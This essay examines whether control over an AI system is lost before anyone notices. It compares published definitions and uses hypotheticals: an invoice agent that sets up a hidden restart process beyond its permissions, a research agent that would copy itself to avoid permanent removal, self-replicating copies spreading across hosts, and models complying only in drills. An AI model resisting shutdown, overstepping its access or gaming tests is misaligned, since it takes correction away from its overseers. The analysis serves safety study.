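# Undetected loss of control over AI systems: does control count as lost before anyone notices?

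## What it means to lose control of an AI system without noticing

In writing on AI safety, loss of control means roughly that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system for which they are responsible. The loss can be obvious, as when a system ignores a command or keeps running while its operators try to switch it off. But operators can also lose the ability to stop a system without finding out, because they have had no reason to try. Published definitions differ on whether this already counts as loss of control, and some do not address it.

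Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop, with tools for acting on its own) to process supplier invoices. The company rents the model from an AI developer and runs the agent on its own servers. In January its engineers write a shutdown procedure that revokes the agent's login and then stops its process. In March the agent, which has instructions to keep overnight jobs from stalling, uses its permissions to set up a second process under a maintenance account. That process restarts the agent with a fresh login whenever it stops. The shutdown procedure doesn't disable the maintenance account, so if somebody ran it, the agent would be back within a minute. But nobody ever runs it. The invoices get paid, the control panel shows the agent working normally, and the managers believe they can switch it off whenever they like.

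The company here is the operator, meaning the people or organisation responsible for running the system and entitled to correct it, which covers redirecting, modifying, restricting and shutting it down. The case is deliberately ordinary. The agent has no plan to resist anyone, and the company could repair the fault in an afternoon if it knew about it. A more alarming version, in which the agent hides the second process to survive a shutdown, would differ in many ways, but the procedure would have the same result when someone tried it.

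### Four things under one name

"Loss of control" conflates four things in this story. The first is a state in which an attempt to shut the agent down would fail. The agent has been in that state since March, even on days when nothing happens. The second is a demand, an occasion when operators try to correct the system, which this company has not yet had. The third is an observed failure, in which someone sees a correction fail or sees the agent break out of its limits. The fourth is the operators' belief about their own ability to correct the system, which is mistaken in this company.

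A company can lose control of an agent, and even regain it, without anyone noticing. Suppose an engineer runs the shutdown procedure one Friday evening. The panel tracks only the original process, so it switches to "stopped", and the engineer goes home. A minute later the agent is running again. The procedure has failed, but no one has observed the failure, and the engineer's false belief that the agent is under control is now firmer because a test seems to support it. Or suppose a routine server update deletes the maintenance account in May. The company then regains control without ever learning that it had lost it.

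Crossing the state with the belief gives four cases.

| | Operators believe they can correct the system | Operators believe they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **An attempt would succeed** | Control held and believed | False alarm |
| **An attempt would fail** | Unnoticed loss of control | Noticed loss of control |

The two cases in the left-hand column are hard to tell apart from inside the company, because the panel looks the same, people are just as confident, and the incident log is empty in both. Only using the control, in a real situation or a test, could reveal the difference, and on the Friday evening just described even real use did not. Engineers call this a latent failure, one that has already happened but shows only when someone tries to use the failed part.

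False alarms also do harm. An engineer might find an unfamiliar process in the logs, conclude that the agent has escaped and halt all payments for a week, even though the process was harmless and the shutdown would have worked. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, worry that loose definitions will encourage such false alarms and make people sceptical about loss of control in general.

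The table is simplified. The company might be unable to shut the agent down but still be able to cap its spending at the bank. A procedure might work nine times in ten. The engineers and the managers might believe different things. More seriously, the belief in the table concerns only whether the operators *could* correct the agent, not whether they would notice that it needed correcting. A company can be right that its shutdown procedure works and still fail to notice that the agent has been paying a fraudulent supplier since the spring. In the table, that company falls under "control held and believed", which some people will find hard to accept.

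Loss of control goes unnoticed when a command would not work and the feedback does not show this. The hazard-analysis questions in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) separate these two faults. In some scenarios, a controller does the wrong thing because its feedback is corrupted, late or incorrect. In others, the feedback and the command are both right, but something blocks the command, or the system receives it and does not respond as expected. The restarting invoice agent is an example of a system that does not respond as expected. On its own, that fault would be discovered the first time someone ran the procedure and checked the result properly. It stays hidden because the panel does not show the maintenance account.

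Whether an unnoticed loss is already bad for anyone is less obvious. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports two views from the literature. The first is that losing control over an AI system is itself a psychological harm, whatever else follows. The second, which the paper describes as more common, is that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm later. An unnoticed loss is hard to count as a psychological harm, since nobody knows enough to be distressed, but it fits the second view well. From March onwards the company depends on an agent it cannot stop, and any later error by the agent will do more damage than the company has planned for.

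### What the published definitions require

Stix and colleagues surveyed the AI literature and found no settled definition of loss of control. They did not find one they could use in other industries either. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path or that a remote pilot is unable to command a drone. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public sources might reveal losses of control, called the concept "poorly defined to date". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that there is a more basic problem, which is that even people who discuss loss of control at length tend not to establish what control is.

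Four texts are useful to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research for governments, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the EU's code for AI developers, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety chapter. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for the research institute RAND. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems.

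| Text | Central wording | What it turns on | Does the invoice agent count in April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Systems operate "outside of anyone's control"; regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" | Ability, plus the cost of recovery | No |
| Samwald and colleagues (EU Code) | Humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Ability | Yes, with a stretch |
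| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an AI, with unintended consequences | Failed oversight, plus an outcome | Not yet |
| U.S. Senate bill | The system breaks instructions or rules, exceeds its intended scope, subverts shutdown, and so on | Behaviour | Yes |

The Safety Report's definition of loss of control depends on whether anyone is able to control the system, though only the glossary makes this clear. There, Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. The complaint of Chin and colleagues therefore does not quite hold for this text. Under this definition, a system can be outside control even if nobody has tried to influence or halt it. A model that had quietly copied itself to servers nobody knew about could qualify from the first day. The invoice agent does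 not qualify, because the system must be outside "anyone's" control and the developer who rents out the model can still cut it off, and because the problem is easy to repair.

The wording about recovery is new. The 2025 edition used "no clear path to regaining control", and the 2026 edition keeps that phrase in its glossary but uses the wording in the table in its chapter on loss of control. The two phrases differ in meaning when nobody has noticed the loss. Whether a path is clear depends partly on who is looking for it, and operators who do not know they have lost control are not looking. The new wording concerns what recovery would require, which does not depend on what anyone believes. Usage is still divided. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording because it limits attention to catastrophic cases, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety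 Research Priorities* (2026) retains the old.

Whether a loss of control is noticed is independent of whether it is irrecoverable, though either phrase makes the two easy to confuse. A loss is irrecoverable if no later action by the operators would reverse it. The invoice agent is out of its operators' control without their noticing, but they could easily bring it back. A system that openly spread to thousands of machines abroad might be noticed within the hour and never brought back.

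The EU Code's definition, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, explicitly refers to people's ability to control a model. The word "reliably" matters because a shutdown that succeeds once by luck would not show that they have this ability. The definition sets no condition on recovery, so Stix and colleagues read it as leaving room for losses that people can reverse. The invoice agent fits this definition of loss of control more naturally than it fits the others, even if nobody has tried to stop it. The fit is imperfect because the definition refers to a "model", whereas the company cannot shut down an agent, which is software built around a model. The developer can still modify or withdraw the model itself. Strictly speaking, the definition also describes a category of risk that developers should assess, so nobody drafted it to settle whether a particular company has lost control on a particular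 day.

RAND's definition requires a failure of oversight to have consequences. Somani and colleagues call these unintended and "potentially catastrophic", so they need not be catastrophic, but they must occur. In April there are none, unless the second process itself counts as an unintended consequence, in which case almost any failure of oversight would meet the condition. On the more natural reading, the company is in danger of losing control in April and loses control when the agent does some damage.

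Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines loss of control by the system's conduct, listing seven alternatives, any one of which is enough. The invoice agent probably meets the condition of operating beyond the scope that its operators intended, since no engineer meant it to use the maintenance account. But it would meet that condition even if the shutdown procedure worked perfectly. If instead the agent behaved impeccably and an engineer accidentally broke the shutdown procedure while moving the company to new servers, the company could no longer stop its agent, yet nothing in the bill's list would cover this. So a system can meet the bill's definition while its operators can still stop it, or fail to meet it when they can't. The definition is also very broad, since a chatbot that disregards one instruction would seem to qualify. A more recent bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER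 Act* (2026), classes loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident", as California's law on AI incidents does, but its list of defined terms has no entry for loss of control.

None of the four definitions depends on what operators know. All four texts do discuss systems deceiving their operators. Bengio and colleagues list deception among the capabilities that could enable loss of control, the EU Code names it as a possible source of the risk, Somani and colleagues count it as a warning sign, and Hawley and Blumenthal give it a separate heading, "scheming behavior". But the company with the invoice agent is ignorant because it wrote a procedure in January and did not look again, not because the agent deceived anyone. None of the definitions mentions that kind of ignorance.

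Academic definitions come closer. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say loss of control occurs when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system, and they treat prediction as a precondition of steering. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which they say requires a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. By this definition, an operator whose sensing has failed has lost part of their control, even if every switch works. Chin and colleagues also insist that control is always relative to someone and to some level. In the case of the invoice agent, the company has lost control of it, but the developer of the underlying model has not.

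Writers on the subject also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system undermines or gets around human oversight. In passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they have come to rely on the system or can no longer follow its decisions. The chapter by Bengio and colleagues covers only active loss, while the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both. Either kind can go unnoticed, and the invoice agent example involves some of both.

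### Three answers, and what hangs on them

One could take three positions on the company's situation. Under the capacity-based definition, operators have lost control once an attempt to correct the system would fail, even if nobody makes one. Under the observation-based definition, they have lost it only when correction or containment has failed and somebody has observed the failure. Under the knowledge-based definition, they have control only while they know enough about the system to see when it needs correction.

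Suppose the company tries to stop the agent in November, watches it come back, finds the second process, and has to record the incident in a register. Under the capacity-based definition, the loss began in March, so the detection lag (the time between the start of a loss and its discovery) was eight months. Under the observation-based definition, the loss happened in November and there was hardly any lag. Under the knowledge-based definition, it began in March at the latest, and perhaps in January if the company never had the means to see what the agent was doing. If the server update in May had deleted the maintenance account, the company would have recorded no incident, which would be correct only under the observation-based definition.

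The two definitions also lead to different risk estimates. To estimate how likely a company is to lose control of an agent this year, a forecaster using the capacity-based definition has to estimate how many shutdown procedures would fail. Under the observation-based definition, the estimate also depends on how often companies try their procedures and how carefully they watch the result, so a company can lower its measured risk by never trying. This is a weakness of the observation-based definition, but the capacity-based one requires forecasters to estimate something that may leave no trace. Uuk and colleagues warn that, in the most severe scenarios, incidents after deployment may not be detectable. If they are right, a regulator can learn little from a year without recorded incidents about how many operators could stop their systems, unless it also knows how many tried.

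## The view that control is lost when the ability to correct is lost

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's code for AI developers, defines loss of control in terms of an "ability". Barrett and colleagues also write of humans losing "the ability to exert control" over AI systems. People keep most abilities while they aren't using them, but they can also lose an ability during that time. A swimmer who tears her shoulder on Monday can't swim on Tuesday, even if she doesn't go near the water until the weekend. If control is an ability in this ordinary sense, the company with the invoice agent lost it in March, although nobody tried to stop the agent for months afterwards.

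The drafters' choice of word only weakly supports the capacity-based definition, because drafters can choose badly. A better argument for the definition dates back more than three hundred years.

### Locke's locked room

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagines that somebody carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has longed to see. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke thinks he stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to going, but since he has no power to leave, he is not free in this respect.

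The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains that freedom for Locke is a "two-way" power. A woman is free with respect to leaving a room when she could leave if she chose to and could stay if she chose to. The man in the story has only the power to stay. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Locke On Freedom*, he neither knows nor believes that he cannot get out, because he was asleep when he came in.

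The invoice company's managers are in much the same position. They want the agent to run, and it does, so they would discover the problem only if they came to want something else.

The story also bears on when a loss happens. If the man tries the door at ten o'clock and it doesn't open, most people would say he had been locked in since the key turned and found out at ten. If his host instead quietly unlocks the door at nine and he walks out at ten, he was still locked in until nine, although he will never know it. The capacity-based definition treats the invoice agent the same way, including in the version where a server update deletes the maintenance account in May.

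One objection is that Locke was writing about a person's freedom to act, whereas controlling a machine is more like steering a boat, which is something one does. Chin and colleagues lean this way when they call being in control "an active state". But their definition also favours Locke in one respect, because it excludes goals that are a foregone conclusion. Humanity does not count as controlling the sunrise, however reliably the sun comes up when people want it to. From March onwards the agent will keep running whatever the managers do with their shutdown procedure, so its running is rather like the sunrise. People also distinguish between having control and exercising it. For example, it matters a good deal whether a night watchman's alarm works, even if he doesn't touch it for a year.

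The ability to correct also matters in practice when no one is using it, because operators make decisions that rely on it. Suppose that in April the managers let the agent pay invoices of up to £50,000 without a signature because they believe they can always stop it if something looks wrong. That decision is a mistake on the day they make it. If a definition implies that the company still has control in April, there is no obvious way to explain under that definition what the mistake was.

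### Time, means and threshold

"An attempt would fail" is too crude as it stands, because attempts differ. The definition becomes more useful when it has a probability in it:

R(t) = the probability that correction succeeds within time τ, if the operators attempt it at time t with means M.

Control is lost at time t when R(t) is below a threshold θ.

R(t) is the chance of success given the system's actual state, regardless of how confident the operators are. In April the managers would probably put their chance of stopping the agent at 99%, but with the written procedure alone R(t) is zero. The procedure stops the agent for up to a minute, but success has to last, so this doesn't count as a shutdown.

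The table gives invented values of R(t) for the invoice agent on a Tuesday morning in April. The values are for a case in which the engineers check the result of each step and see when the agent has come back.

| Means M | τ = 5 minutes | τ = 4 hours | τ = 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written shutdown procedure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything the engineers can do on the company's servers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
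| The same, plus cutting the power to the server room | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With θ at 0.9, the company has lost control under every time limit if it can use only its written procedure. If its engineers may do anything on the servers short of cutting the power, it has lost control under the five-minute and four-hour limits but not under the two-day limit. If θ is lowered to 0.75, it has not lost control under the four-hour limit either. If the company is prepared to cut the power and stop everything else that runs in that room, it never lost control.

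The parameters are not arbitrary. The time limit, for example, should depend on the harm that the correction is supposed to prevent. If the agent pays suppliers in a batch every night, the operators have some hours to correct it, but they might have only seconds if it trades shares. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists "high velocity" among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, meaning that the risk can materialise faster than people can mitigate it. Chin and colleagues likewise count too little reaction time among the ways people lose control.

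Only means of correction that the operators have and would use should count. If the managers would never cut the power because the hospital next door shares the supply, the bottom row of the table is irrelevant to them.

The threshold θ expresses the Code's word "reliably" as a number. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "reliable" to whoever sets the goal, though they mention that engineers often set figures, such as 95% uptime for a piece of equipment. It seems reasonable for θ to rise with the stakes. A 90% chance of stopping an agent may be good enough if it handles invoices, but probably not if it has access to a power grid. Any sharp threshold also treats nearly identical values differently for no good reason, such as 0.899 and 0.901 when θ is 0.9. When R(t) is known, it is therefore better to report its value than just whether it meets the threshold.

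R(t) can also vary with the time of day. If the only engineer who understands the servers goes to bed at midnight, R(t) for a one-hour time limit may fall below θ every night and recover every morning. On this view, the company then loses control of its agent each night and regains it each morning. This describes a real weakness, though it sounds odd, since a company that found this out would probably arrange night cover or stop the overnight payments.

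Whether control is lost also depends on who tries to correct the agent. A clerk who can use only the control panel has an R(t) of zero. The developer who rents out the underlying model could cut off the agent's access in minutes, so its R(t) might be 0.99. The company can count the developer's switch among its own means of correction only if its contract entitles it to demand a cutoff at any hour. Otherwise, the company has lost control of the agent, even though the developer could still stop it.

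Some of the disagreement between published definitions comes from these settings. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, M covers anything anyone could do at less than extreme cost, and τ is very long. The EU Code's wording suggests ordinary means and a shorter time. Both definitions are based on the capacity to correct, and they give different results for the invoice agent mostly because they cover different attempts at correction.

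Suppose that Locke's door has a combination lock, and the man doesn't know the code. Pressing the right four digits would let him out, but most people would still say that he can't leave. The means M must therefore include only what operators could carry out starting from what they know. The engineer who trusts the control panel on Friday evening stops after the first step because the panel shows "stopped", and further access wouldn't help. So ignorance matters to the capacity-based definition when it would make an attempt fail, whether or not the operators know that the attempt would fail or would ever see a reason to make one.

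### Systems that comply until somebody is serious

A genuine test would expose the invoice agent's fault. A system that accepts minor corrections but not serious ones is a harder case.

A hypothetical research agent obeys every small instruction, including when engineers rewrite its prompts, narrow its permissions or pause it for an hour. It can also read their planning tickets, and if it found one for its permanent removal, it would first copy itself to another machine. Nobody has written such a ticket. Can the engineers shut the agent down today?

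Philosophers have written extensively about a similar puzzle, mostly using ordinary objects such as glasses and wires as examples. The puzzle concerns dispositions, which are readinesses to respond in a certain way, as fragile things are ready to break. On the obvious account, called the simple conditional analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample that C. B. Martin published in 1994. A dead wire is connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, so it is live according to the simple analysis, even though it is dead. In the version retold in *Minkish dispositions*, the wire stays live only while the contact lasts, so anyone who tested it would find it live, although it is dead before and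 after the test.

The machine can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead the moment something touches it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) calls a disposition finkish if it "would straight away vanish if put to the test". In Lewis's best-known example, a sorcerer who is fond of a particular glass leaves it as it is, but will instantly cast a spell to make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. Lewis insists that the glass is fragile even though it wouldn't break if struck, because it is physically identical to the other fragile glasses from the same production line.

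Lewis revises the simple analysis to get this result. Roughly, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property which, *if the object kept it for long enough*, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. The sorcerer's glass has a molecular structure of that kind, though it would lose that structure if struck. On this analysis, the research agent may well be disposed to accept shutdown, because it has some internal configuration that produces compliance, and it would comply if that configuration survived the shutdown attempt.

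This does not help the engineers, because the configuration would not survive the attempt. Lewis's account describes what the glass is like, but someone who must break it to escape a burning building needs to know what would happen if they tried, and so does an operator. R(t) concerns what would happen if the operators tried. For the research agent, its value for permanent removal is near zero, whatever one says about the agent's dispositions. The capacity-based definition therefore keeps the simple conditional that many philosophers have given up, but uses it to define what operators can do, whereas the counterexamples are to its use in defining what objects are like.

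Some philosophers would disagree with Lewis about the agent. The sorcerer is outside the glass, whereas the research agent's own workings would remove its compliance. *Unfinkable dispositions* argues that an object's own workings cannot interfere with its dispositions in this way. If that is right, the agent was never disposed to accept shutdown. Lewis, however, allows that one object can have two opposite dispositions at once, one of them finkish. On his view, the engineers who report that the agent is compliant and the critics who say it would resist could both be right.

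The invoice agent has a different fault. The original process is ready to stop, and it stops and stays stopped, but another process undoes the result. This is closer to what the literature calls masking, as when packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. According to *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018), Lewis's account handles finkish cases but fails on masked ones. The two kinds of case need no separate treatment under R(t), because the correction fails in both.

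One detail of Lewis's discussion, about timing, helps in defining R(t) properly. Lewis points out that many responses take time to complete, so a disposition can disappear after the stimulus arrives but before the response is finished. This answers a sceptic who might say that if the disposition is still there when the stimulus arrives, only instantaneous magic could prevent the response. A reverse electro-fink could simply be a fast circuit-breaker, which lets a current begin to flow and cuts it off before it can electrocute anyone. A shutdown also takes time. The research agent could acknowledge the command, close its open files and save its work while the copy was under way. Engineers who watched only the first few seconds would see a compliant system, so R(t) has to refer to completed corrections.

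Lewis also considers objects that lose a disposition before the stimulus arrives, because an earlier event causes both the stimulus and the loss. Calculations of R(t) for AI systems should allow for this kind of warning, because real shutdowns have meetings and planning tickets before them, and a system with access to the office network may read about them. R(t) could be 0.95 for a surprise attempt at noon but 0.05 for an attempt with the usual week of preparation. The attempt should therefore include its ordinary preparations and be timed from the first one the system could detect. A surprise attempt is then a different means, and possibly a much better one. A sceptic can object that when people ask what would happen if someone struck a glass at noon, they normally hold the morning fixed and don't imagine extra events leading up to the blow. This objection has some force for glasses, but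 leaving out the preparations would be a serious mistake for AI systems.

The electro-fink reacts to any conductor, whether an electrician is testing the wire or somebody has touched it by accident, but a capable AI model might be able to tell a drill from a real shutdown and comply only in the drill. The EU Code's definition of deception includes a similar case, in which a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. If a model complies only in drills, R(t) may be low even though every drill has gone well. Whether anyone can measure R(t) for such a model is a separate problem.

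### How an unnoticed loss becomes permanent

A loss is irrecoverable if, from some date on, R(t) is practically zero for every time limit and every means the operators have. A loss of control in the everyday sense requires much less. For example, the company has lost control in this sense if it fails to stop its agent within four hours, even if it is sure to succeed by Thursday.

An agent might copy itself to a rented server outside its operator's network. On day one there is a single copy, and an email to the hosting company would be enough to get it shut down. By day thirty the copy has opened accounts with several other hosts and is earning money to pay for them. By day ninety there are hundreds of copies in a dozen countries, and the operator can't find most of them. With a time limit of a month and every means available to the operator, R(t) might be 0.99 on day one, 0.6 on day thirty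 and close to zero on day ninety. For much of that time, the operator could have recovered control if it had known about the copies.

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The danger depends on how long detection takes compared with the time the operators have before recovery becomes impossible. Suppose they have 90 days, and the chance of discovery is the same each day. If detection takes m days on average, the probability that they find out too late is e^(−90/m). This is about 5% for an average of 30 days and about 37% for an average of 90 days. Tripling the average detection time therefore makes a permanent loss about seven times as likely. Assuming a constant chance of discovery understates the risk if the system is getting better at hiding, and overstates it if hundreds of copies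 are easier to notice than one.

In this example, ignorance is a powerful cause of permanence but not part of what permanence is. The invoice agent's second process doesn't spread or acquire anything, so removing it takes an afternoon on day ninety, just as it would on day one.

The ninety-day case is, I think, the best reason for dating a loss from the failure of the ability.

In this example, there were three months in which an email or some determined detective work could have ended the loss of control, and those months are when a warning is most useful. If the loss began only when somebody noticed it, it would begin when it was already permanent, and there would be no name for those three months.

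Recovering control over a system is also different from undoing what it did. Stix and colleagues measure what they call persistence by how hard it is to prevent a system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. A company that regains control of its invoice agent in November may never recover the money it lost in the intervening months, even though the loss of control was temporary.

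### Objections

A philosopher might doubt that there is any fact about what would have happened if the company had tried to stop its agent in April, since nobody tried. The engineer on duty might have mistyped the command, or a colleague might have happened to notice the maintenance account. If there is no such fact, the claim that control was lost is not definitely true or false.

This worry is easy to answer for the invoice agent, because the second process and the gap in the written procedure are facts about April that settle what the procedure would have done. Where the result would have depended on who was on duty, a probability is appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar account by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. On their account, an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of all the scenarios in which the stimulus occurs,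 where each scenario specifies everything causally relevant. What counts as suitable depends partly on context. R(t) can be read as this kind of proportion, where the scenarios are attempts at correction and θ is the suitable proportion.

This leaves open which scenarios to include and how much weight to give each. The choice makes little difference for most systems, because R(t) will be close to zero or one on any sensible choice. It matters a great deal for the research agent, because surprise attempts would mostly succeed and planned ones would mostly fail. The objection has a point in this case, since "the engineers can shut it down" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the kind of attempt. But the engineers can resolve this by specifying it.

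A second objection is that the definition is far too broad. Many existing systems disobey instructions, and nobody is afraid of them. Stix and colleagues observe that the EU Code's wording arguably applies to an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test, because its user cannot "reliably direct" it to do the task. They also cite a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it to make no changes, and note that regaining control in that kind of case was simple.

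R(t) is narrower than the Code's wording here, which is "direct, modify, or shut down". Under that wording, losing any one of these abilities seems to be enough for control to be lost. R(t) concerns whether correction succeeds with all the means available. Disobedience lowers it only by preventing correction, so a disobedient chatbot whose user can close the window still has an R(t) of practically one.

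The database case is harder for this view. If the deletion took a few seconds, the operators could not have stopped it in time, so they lost control for those seconds if τ is set by the speed of the harm. If τ is an hour, they had control throughout, even though the database was deleted. Defenders of the capacity-based definition should probably accept that short, minor losses of control are common, and treat the severity of a loss as a separate question from whether it occurred. Stix and colleagues offer a way to do this by classing events that are relatively easy to contain as "deviation" and reserving "bounded" and "strict" loss of control for great damage and human extinction, respectively. They put the line between the first two at roughly $1.4 billion in economic damage, so the invoice agent's payments to fraudulent suppliers would count as "deviation" unless they caused damage on that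 scale. The drawback is that "loss of control" becomes a less alarming phrase, and officials who hear it often may start to ignore it.

The third objection is that no operator could certify that it has control. The operator would have to show that attempts to correct the system would succeed at any time, including attempts it has never made, even though the system might behave differently in a drill. Nobody could meet this standard, so it may seem pointless.

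Part of this rests on a confusion between having control and proving it. Locke's man cannot prove from his armchair that the door is open, but it may be open. The definition doesn't require certainty either, since θ is less than one. A definition that made control easy to prove would have to leave out the possibility that an untried control doesn't work, which operators need to know about.

The objection is reasonable when the definition is used as a legal test. A regulator that penalised companies for every unnoticed loss would punish many of them for something they had no practical way to discover, and a licence that required proof of control might be impossible to grant for the most capable systems. The EU Code avoids this difficulty because developers who follow it assess and mitigate the risk of losing the ability to correct a system, which they can do without proving that they have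 it. The invoice company's equivalent duty would be modest, since it would only have to run the shutdown procedure from time to time and check, by some means other than the control panel, that the agent stays off.

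## The view that control is lost only when a failure is observed

If a regulator can't fairly punish companies for losses they had no way to discover, the obvious alternative is to act on failures that somebody has seen. Under the observation-based definition, the company with the invoice agent loses control in November, when its engineers try to stop the agent and see it start again. Until then, the company has a faulty shutdown procedure but has not lost control.

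This view is mostly implicit in how incident registers and reporting rules work, since a register can contain only what somebody has noticed and recorded. Bengio, Chin, Stix and their colleagues all describe loss of control without requiring that anyone notice it. The case for the view must therefore rest largely on regulators' and record-keepers' reasons for working this way, some of which are good.

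### Why wait for a failure

Lenders face a similar choice. A shop may run out of money in March and have no payment due until June. For those three months it is insolvent, possibly without the owner knowing, but it hasn't defaulted. Loan contracts usually give the bank its main remedies on default, because a judge can check a bank statement to see whether the payment arrived on time. Accountants may disagree for years about whether the shop could have paid in April.

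The failed shutdown in November has the same advantages. It has a date and witnesses, and if the company's insurer disputes it, perhaps by arguing that the engineer mistyped the command, there are logs to settle the argument. The regulator can order a repair.

Suppose instead that a former employee writes to the regulator in April, claiming that the company couldn't stop its agent if it tried. The company replies that it could. The regulator could order the company to try, which would settle the matter for this agent. But if the attempt fails, the regulator has an observed failure and no longer needs a wider definition of loss of control. If the complaint concerns some day last year, or a system like the research agent that obeys every order except one for its permanent removal, a test now may show too little for the company to clear its name or for the regulator to prove its case.

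Claims about what a system would do can sometimes be proved. A backup of the company's servers from April would contain the second process and the maintenance account, and a competent engineer could work out from it what the shutdown procedure would have done. The argument that such claims cannot be proved is much stronger for systems whose response depends on whether the operators are serious.

Fairness also requires that a duty start with something the person under it can recognise. If companies had to report a loss of control within 15 days of its start, the invoice company would have broken the law by mid-April at the latest, with no chance of obeying it.

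Someone who holds the observation-based view can borrow a name for the months in which an agent is spreading and its operators could still stop it if they knew, a period that the capacity-based definition already names. Stix and colleagues say that a society is in a "state of vulnerability" when advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a malfunction or a system pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The term fits a company well enough too. The invoice company would be vulnerable from March and lose control in November.

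With that amendment, the disagreement is partly about words. It still has consequences, because registers collect losses and nobody has to report a vulnerability.

### Apollo Research's warning and its scale

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research think control can be lost without a witness, so they don't hold the observation-based view. But their worry about false alarms, which they call "crying wolf", supports it. An official who receives forty notices a month about companies that might be unable to stop their software will probably stop reading them, and requiring an observed failure would reduce the number of notices.

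But the researchers also warn that a vague definition could keep people from recognising early warning signs. Waiting for an observed failure reduces the first danger and increases the second, so the warning doesn't settle which definition to use.

Apollo's own remedy is its scale of deviation, bounded and strict loss of control. To build it, the researchers reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They placed each scenario on two axes, severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Economic damage serves as the measure of both, on a logarithmic scale:

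position = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale is logarithmic and runs from 0, for an event that costs one dollar, to 100, for one that costs $550 trillion. The threshold between "deviation" and "bounded" loss of control is $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. That figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 U.S. government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. The others include engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure.

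The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, or 71 on the scale. So none of them falls within "deviation", the category that would include nearly everything that has happened so far. An official can use the scale to see that an event is small, but the literature on catastrophes shaped the scale, and it is of little use for distinguishing between small events.

The scale has a more specific difficulty with losses that nobody has noticed. Because the researchers use the same estimate for severity and persistence, every scenario lies on the diagonal. They accept that the two can differ and invite others to find better measures. The two would differ most for a hidden copy of a model sitting idle on a rented server, which has hurt nobody but may be extremely hard to get rid of. Priced by the damage so far, it scores close to zero on both axes. An analyst could price the damage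 it might do later, but that would be a forecast. In practice the scale works best on events that are over and whose damage can be priced, so it is well suited for use alongside a register of observed failures.

### What California's law counts

The observation-based view should be easiest to find in reporting laws. California was the first U.S. state to pass a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It therefore doesn't cover the invoice company, but it may cover the developer that rents out the underlying model.

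The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. The list was broader in the summer of 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that July, contains the earlier text with the committee's amendments.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft, as amended | SB 53 as enacted |
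|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Counts | Counts only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Counts | Counts |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death, bodily injury or loss of property | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Counts | Counts if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |
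| A model first reaches a danger threshold that its developer has set | Counts | Not on the list |

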